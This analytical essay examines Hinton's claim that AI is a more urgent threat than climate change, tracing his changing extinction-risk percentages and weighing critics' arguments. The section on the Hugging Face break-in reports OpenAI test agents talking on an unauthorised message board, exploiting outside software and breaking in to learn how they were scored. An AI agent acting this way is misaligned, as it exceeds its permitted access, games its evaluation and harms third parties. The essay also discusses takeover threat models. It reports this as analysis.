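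Building fewer data centres could therefore serve people worried about either threat, but none of this shows which threat is more urgent.

In *A human environmentalism*, McKibben (2026) still calls the greenhouse effect "by far the biggest threat" the world has faced, but he also wants to "pull the plug" on AI, to the extent that anyone still can. He complains that data centres use up clean power needed to replace fossil fuels, and he takes seriously the people who think AI might kill billions. The headlines of 2023 did not allow for holding both views.

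### The comparison returns in 2026

The comparison was common when McKibben was writing. The Spectator's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026), published on 4 September, made a much stronger claim than Hinton had made to Reuters. It opens with a Russian drone that chose its own target at a Ukrainian petrol station and killed three civilians. That is a serious harm, but people sent the drone, so it is poor evidence for a machine takeover. On 12 October, Chico Harlan compared the two threats in The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026). According to the standfirst, both are human-caused and frightening, and AI has "raced to the forefront of the global conversation". That claim about attention was plainly true that autumn, but it does not show that AI had become the greater danger.

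Others used the comparison to judge how seriously to take warnings about AI. Palladium's *Frontier Panic* likened these warnings to "prophecies of climate chaos" to discount both. Steffen, who forecasts the effects of climate change for a living, drew the opposite lesson in *Is AI digital coal?* (2026). He argued that in both cases risks grow unnoticed and politicians deny them until the damage is obvious. But he thought the cases differed in one respect, because some people in AI profit from describing the worst case, which makes their product sound powerful, while Exxon would hardly have boasted in 1972 that its oil would melt the ice caps.

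Six philosophers and computer scientists made the fullest case against the comparison on 4 November, in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026). Their good news is that any rational estimate of p(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, should be "minuscule". They argue that a significant p(doom) presupposes that companies will soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Their main target is a September paper by Alan Chan, Hinton, Bengio and others, who expect AI to be doing all AI research by 2028 and an intelligence explosion to follow.

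Hattiangadi and five colleagues reply that progress depends on many things, including chip design, data and training methods. Any of these could become a bottleneck, and progress may also require breakthroughs in cognitive science that nobody has made yet. They add that nobody can give a precise roadmap to AGI, and that anyone who knew how to build it "would have done so already". The companies are therefore relying on AI to find the way by itself, and the six see no evidence that it can.

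The race to build AGI may hasten irreversible climate change, which they do regard as an existential risk. They expect AI to account for 3 per cent of global energy consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels supplying most of the increase. Even if AGI could solve the climate crisis, they see little reason to think it would arrive in time.

Their point about bottlenecks is a good argument against anyone who is confident about 2028, but it supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. They call the claim that AGI is close "highly uncertain", then a few lines later make p(doom) vanishingly small. An event can't be highly uncertain if its probability is close to zero. Knowing how to do something is also different from having done it. American engineers had a workable plan for reaching the Moon years before anyone landed there. And the argument is about this decade, whereas the range Hinton gave in 2023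 extended to 20 years and beyond.

They also hold climate change to a looser standard than AI. They cite the UN's projection of 2.8°C of warming by 2100, which is not a forecast of extinction or of civilisation's permanent ruin. That much warming would be a disaster for a great many people, but it would also take a chain of uncertain steps to lead to either outcome.

If people don't know how to build machines more intelligent than themselves, they also ask, why think that the machines people build will be able to? But people have already built machines that do things their makers can't. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, which none of its programmers could have done.

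Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so AlphaGo could play itself millions of times and learn from the results. Nobody has a comparable way to score general intelligence. The six also argue that writing and debugging code, which AI already does, is hardly enough to produce AGI, and they are right that research takes more than code. But they also report that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, exploited real weaknesses in outside software when the tasks OpenAI had set them seemed impossible. AI can sometimes find a method nobody gave it, though developing a theory of intelligence would take far more than that.

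Chan and his co-authors start by observing that AI research is already highly automated. But if AI did 80 per cent of the work instantly and people still needed as long as before for the rest, research would go only five times faster. An intelligence explosion would need AI to take over nearly all of the remaining work too. Chan and his co-authors predict that this will happen in 2028, which the six have good reason to doubt but not to rule out.

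## How does the claim fit his later estimates of the risk?

The forecast for 2028, which Hinton shares with Chan, Bengio and their other co-authors, is the closest he has come to giving a date. He has given percentages much more readily. Most are between 10 and 20 per cent, but they do not all refer to the same event or the same number of years, and he has not given a figure for climate change alongside any of them.

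### The percentages

In May 2023, Hinton gave coin-toss odds more out of ignorance than belief. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he also said in 2023 that AI had about a 10 per cent chance of bringing catastrophe on humanity.

In a 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, Hinton said that he put the existential risk above 50 per cent. He usually gave 10 to 20 per cent to allow for the opinions of other people, who thought the risk was lower. That is a sensible way to treat disagreement among experts, but it means that anyone who averages his public figure with his colleagues' lower estimates counts their opinions twice.

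The best-known figure comes from a BBC Radio 4 interview in December 2024. Macao News (2024) reported that Hinton had raised his estimate of the chance that AI would destroy humanity within 30 years from 10 per cent to as much as 20 per cent. The 30-year period is the outlet's wording, not a quotation from him. Hinton played down the change, beginning his answer with "Not really" when he was asked on the programme whether he had revised his one-in-ten estimate.

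Four months later he told CBS that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of taking over, and called this a wild guess. *Are we creating alien beings?*, dig.watch's summary of his public conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson in July 2025, puts the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20 per cent.

In September 2026 the BBC's Newsnight asked Hinton about a researcher's claim that AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within ten years. 凤凰网 attributes the claim to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, while Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributes it to Evan Hubinger, who had publicly backed Coxon. Hinton replied that 10 per cent did not seem unreasonable, that nobody knew how to estimate it properly, and that it would be foolish to say the chance was only 1 per cent.

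Six weeks later, the headline of Alpañés's (2026) interview in El País, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, quoted him as saying, "I think there's a 1% chance it will destroy us".

| Date | Figure | Event | Time span | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 50%, from a "sloppy" version of Pascal | AI wipes out humanity | none | Lazarus |
| 2023 | about 10% | catastrophe for humanity | none | 凤凰网 |
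| 2024 | above 50% privately; 10–20% allowing for others' views | existential threat | none | session with METR |
| December 2024 | 10–20% | AI destroys humanity | 30 years | BBC Radio 4, via Macao News |
| April 2025 | 10–20%, a "wild guess" | AI takes over | none | CBS |
| July 2025 | 20% | catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years | dig.watch |
| 9 September 2026 | 10% "not unreasonable" (paraphrase) | AI kills everyone | 10 years, in the claim put to him | BBC Newsnight, via 凤凰网 |
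| 13 October 2026 | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | "coming decades" | The Guardian, via Constantin |
| 21 October 2026 | "a 1% chance" | AI will "destroy us" | none | Alpañés |
| 20 November 2026 | "a significant chance" | AI exterminates mankind | none | Kennedy |

Takeover and extinction are different events, since a machine that seized control might keep people alive, as people keep animals. Hinton gives both the same odds. He may believe that takeover would nearly always lead to extinction, but more likely, his range is too rough to separate them.

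### The 1 per cent in El País

If the El País figure was a new estimate, Hinton cut his odds at least tenfold within about a week of the Guardian interview. The contrast may be a little less sharp, because although 凤凰网 has him stating the 10 to 20 per cent in the interview itself, Constantin writes only that he "has put" the chance there, which could refer to an earlier statement. But he had called 1 per cent foolish on Newsnight in September, and by November he was telling Kennedy that there was a significant chance of extermination, the phrase he had used to Lazarus in 2023. If he had really changed his mind, he would have had to change it back within weeks, without any explanation.

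The original Spanish headline, on El País' *Geoffrey Hinton, el padrino de la IA* (2026), has the same number, so the English translation is not at fault. Hinton may have been giving a lower bound, as in "even if there's only a 1 per cent chance". He may have been talking about a narrower event than extinction at any time in the coming decades. Or somebody may have misheard "ten". The lower bound seems most likely, since he likes to argue that a small chance of losing everything is enough to justify action, but that is a guess. Because the headline does not show which explanation is right, it would be a mistake to cite it as his current estimate or as a retreat from his earlier ones.

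### Huang's objection, and the bus

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train AI, so he has a lot to lose from a slowdown. In September 2026 he said on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science". According to 凤凰网, he added that a number does not become scientific because a scientist said it. He also said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong.

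"All" is unfair to Hinton, who backed neural networks for decades while most of his field thought they were a dead end. But he made a famous wrong prediction in 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Huang is also right that Hinton has no method for calculating the risk. He has no record of past superintelligences from which to count disasters, and no model that produces 10 per cent from data. Hinton had said much the same on Newsnight.

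Hinton told the Guardian in October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said that if you were told a bus had a 10 per cent chance of crashing, "you wouldn’t get on the bus".

This argument shows that a 10 per cent risk is too high to ignore, but it does not address Huang's objection, which was to the 10 per cent figure itself. A bus company can count its journeys and crashes, and a passenger who hears "10 per cent" can ask where the figure came from. The passenger can also easily wait for the next bus, whereas Hinton has said that giving up AI would mean giving up better medicine.

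He could have made the point without the number. Nobody would board a bus with a 1 per cent or even a 0.1 per cent chance of crashing either, so the case for precautions holds even if the El País figure is right. But an argument that works equally well at 10 per cent and at 0.1 per cent can't show which of two dangers is greater. If the figure is only a way of saying "this is serious", as Hinton told the Guardian, nobody should use it to show that AI is more serious than climate change.

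### What 10 per cent would mean in a year

The time span matters as much as the percentage. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is the same every year, *a*, and that the total chance over 30 years is 10 per cent. Humanity then has a 90 per cent chance of getting through all 30 years, so (1 − *a*)³⁰ = 0.9, and *a* comes to about 0.35 per cent. The same sum for some of his other figures gives:

| Total chance | Spread over | Chance per year |
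|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 years | 0.03% |
| 10% | 30 years | 0.35% |
| 20% | 30 years | 0.74% |
| 10% | 10 years | 1.05% |
| 20% | 20 years | 1.11% |

The 30 years in the first row comes from the BBC interview, because El País' headline gives no time span. In the second and fourth rows, Hinton accepted the same 10 per cent, first in 2023 and then on Newsnight. If he also accepted the ten years on Newsnight, his estimate of the yearly risk had tripled compared with 10 per cent over 30 years.

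An even spread is only an illustration, and probably a poor description of what Hinton believes. A chatbot that cannot run a company's computers unaided could not seize control of a country, so the risk of takeover should be close to zero until systems become far more capable, then rise steeply. It might fall again if people learned to control them. Most of the 10 per cent could be concentrated in a few years that nobody can identify in advance. If the risk were spread evenly, starting safety research a year later would expose people to roughly another 0.35 per cent of risk if it delayed the remedy by a year. If the risk were concentrated, the same delay could add no risk or expose people to most of it, depending on whether the research finished before the dangerous years began.

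### A matching figure for climate change

Ranking two dangers by probability requires estimates of both, for the same kind of event and over the same period. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made such estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about one in ten from AI that does not share human aims, and about one in a thousand from climate change. On Ord's figures, the existential risk from AI is about a hundred times greater.

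Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if the AI figure is three times too high and the climate figure three times too low, AI is still about 11 times as likely as climate change to cause such a catastrophe (one in 30 against three in a thousand). Readers who trust Ord's judgement therefore have some support for the 2023 headlines that called AI the bigger threat.

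But Ord meant these two figures to count only existential catastrophes. A century of heat and failed harvests that killed hundreds of millions of people would not count if civilisation eventually recovered. Ranking the threats by expected deaths this century, or by the number of people driven from their homes, would require different numbers.

Ord's estimates, like Hinton's, are judgements. Hattiangadi and her five colleagues would rank climate change above AI, since they consider p(doom) minuscule and treat irreversible climate change as an existential risk. Comparing Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent for AI with Ord's one in a thousand for climate change doesn't help, because the two men did not use a common method and Hinton might give a quite different figure for climate if asked.

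### How soon?

None of this directly addresses urgency, which was Hinton's subject in 2023. He has said more about timing, and the dates he gives have moved closer.

In April 2025 Hinton told CBS that AI had developed even faster than he expected, partly because of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Hinton thought artificial general intelligence could arrive in ten years or less. On Newsnight he said that his estimate had fallen from 30–50 years to 10–20, and now to perhaps ten or less, and that others' estimates were much shorter. 凤凰网 presents these as estimates of when a catastrophe would happen. The 30–50 years was originally his estimate for machines more intelligent than people, so he may have meant that again.

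His estimate has moved less in calendar years than this suggests. In May 2023 his range was 2028 to 2043. His later estimate of ten years or less, counted from September 2026, means by 2036, so he has dropped only the years after that.

The 2028 forecast in the September 2026 paper with Chan and Bengio falls at the very start of the old range. Kennedy reported in November that Hinton thinks recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without human help, is close. He may not personally expect it in 2028, since co-authors often agree on a date that some of them would have put earlier or later. If the date is right, though, *T* in the earlier formula is only a couple of years for the start of the process, and any remedy that takes five years to develop would arrive after the process had begun.

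Hinton also used the phrase "a couple of years" to the Guardian in October, but he meant that people have only that long to adapt to the fact that "we're creating alien beings", not that a disaster would happen by then. In 凤凰网's fuller account, he compared this with two earlier adjustments. Copernicus moved people from the centre of the universe, and the Catholic Church took some 360 years to apologise to Galileo. Darwin then made them one animal among others, which Hinton said some people in Kansas still haven't accepted. He said people must now get used to not being the only intelligent beings, and much more quickly.

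Hinton did give a date for a disaster much smaller than extinction. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he told the Guardian in November, "Either later this year or next year we’ll see Chernobyl." He imagined AI, acting alone or on behalf of criminals or a hostile state, attacking the energy supply and causing a "massive brownout" that brings down the financial system or leaves the grid out of action for a long time. He was not necessarily expecting a nuclear accident. He said people could recover from the disaster and that it might frighten world leaders into acting.

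Unlike his percentages, this forecast will turn out right or wrong by the end of 2027. Engineers also know a good deal about how to deal with an AI blackout, which is not true of the danger he described to Reuters. They can keep control systems off the public internet, install manual backups and rehearse restarting a grid. An AI blackout would be urgent in the ordinary sense, because it could be months away and preventing it takes time. It would not make AI a worse threat than climate change, and we would learn little about superintelligence if it didn't happen.

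### The Hugging Face break-in

Hinton's main evidence in 2026 was the attack on Hugging Face that July. OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could hack. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

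Hinton told the Guardian that a few years earlier people had dismissed as science fiction the idea that AI agents would go rogue and learn to talk to each other. "And it’s all happened," he said.

The break-in by OpenAI's agents counts in favour of Hinton's argument from subgoals. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack another company. They broke in because it looked like a way to do better at their task. This is close to the mechanism Hinton described in 2023, and he was still describing it in September 2026, when Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quoted him as saying that an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people".

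The break-in is strong evidence that developers can lose control of capable agents for a time, but much weaker evidence that such agents would try to take control from everyone else, or that they would succeed. The agents broke in to find out how their work would be marked, which did not require them to harm anyone or hold on to power. OpenAI had also assigned them hacking tasks, so their hacking is less surprising than it would have been if they had been booking flights.

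Someone who starts with a 10 per cent estimate of the chance of takeover, and thinks a break-in like this twice as likely in a world heading for takeover as in one that is not, should raise her estimate to about 18 per cent (0.2 divided by 1.1). If she thinks the break-in equally likely in both worlds, because clumsy security would produce it either way, her estimate should not change. Hinton's range was 10 to 20 per cent both before and after the attack. He may have expected something of the sort, but more probably he does not update the figure in this way, which fits his remark that he was not making a prediction.

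### Climate change again

Hinton returned to the comparison in an October 2024 interview, just after he won the Nobel Prize. He said everybody knows what to do about climate change, which is to stop burning carbon, but the political will is missing, partly because large companies make big profits from fossil fuels. With AI, he said, people have much less idea of what will happen or what to do about it.

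This is a better version of what he told Reuters. He still contrasted a known remedy with an unknown one, but he no longer said that things would eventually be okay, and he named the obstacle he had left out in 2023. He also compared how well people understand the two problems, without ranking them by urgency.

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton suggested a direction for a remedy. He proposed that developers give AI something like a mother's instincts, so that it would care about people even after it had surpassed them. The idea comes from his example of the baby who controls its mother. Nobody knows how to build such an instinct into a machine or check that it is there, so the contrast with climate change still holds, though it is slightly weaker than in 2023.

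By the autumn of 2026, Hinton was using buses, aliens and Chernobyl to explain the danger. One of his remarks to the Guardian adds a step missing from his argument in the Reuters interview: "If it takes over, you don’t get a second chance." That is a reason to treat AI as more urgent than climate change even if it is less likely to do harm, provided that a takeover is possible and work done now would help prevent one.

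In his speech at the Nobel banquet in December 2024, Hinton treated how soon the existential threat might arrive as a separate question from how urgently people should respond. He called the threat "longer term", and a few sentences later said that "we urgently need research" on how to stop AI from wanting to take control.
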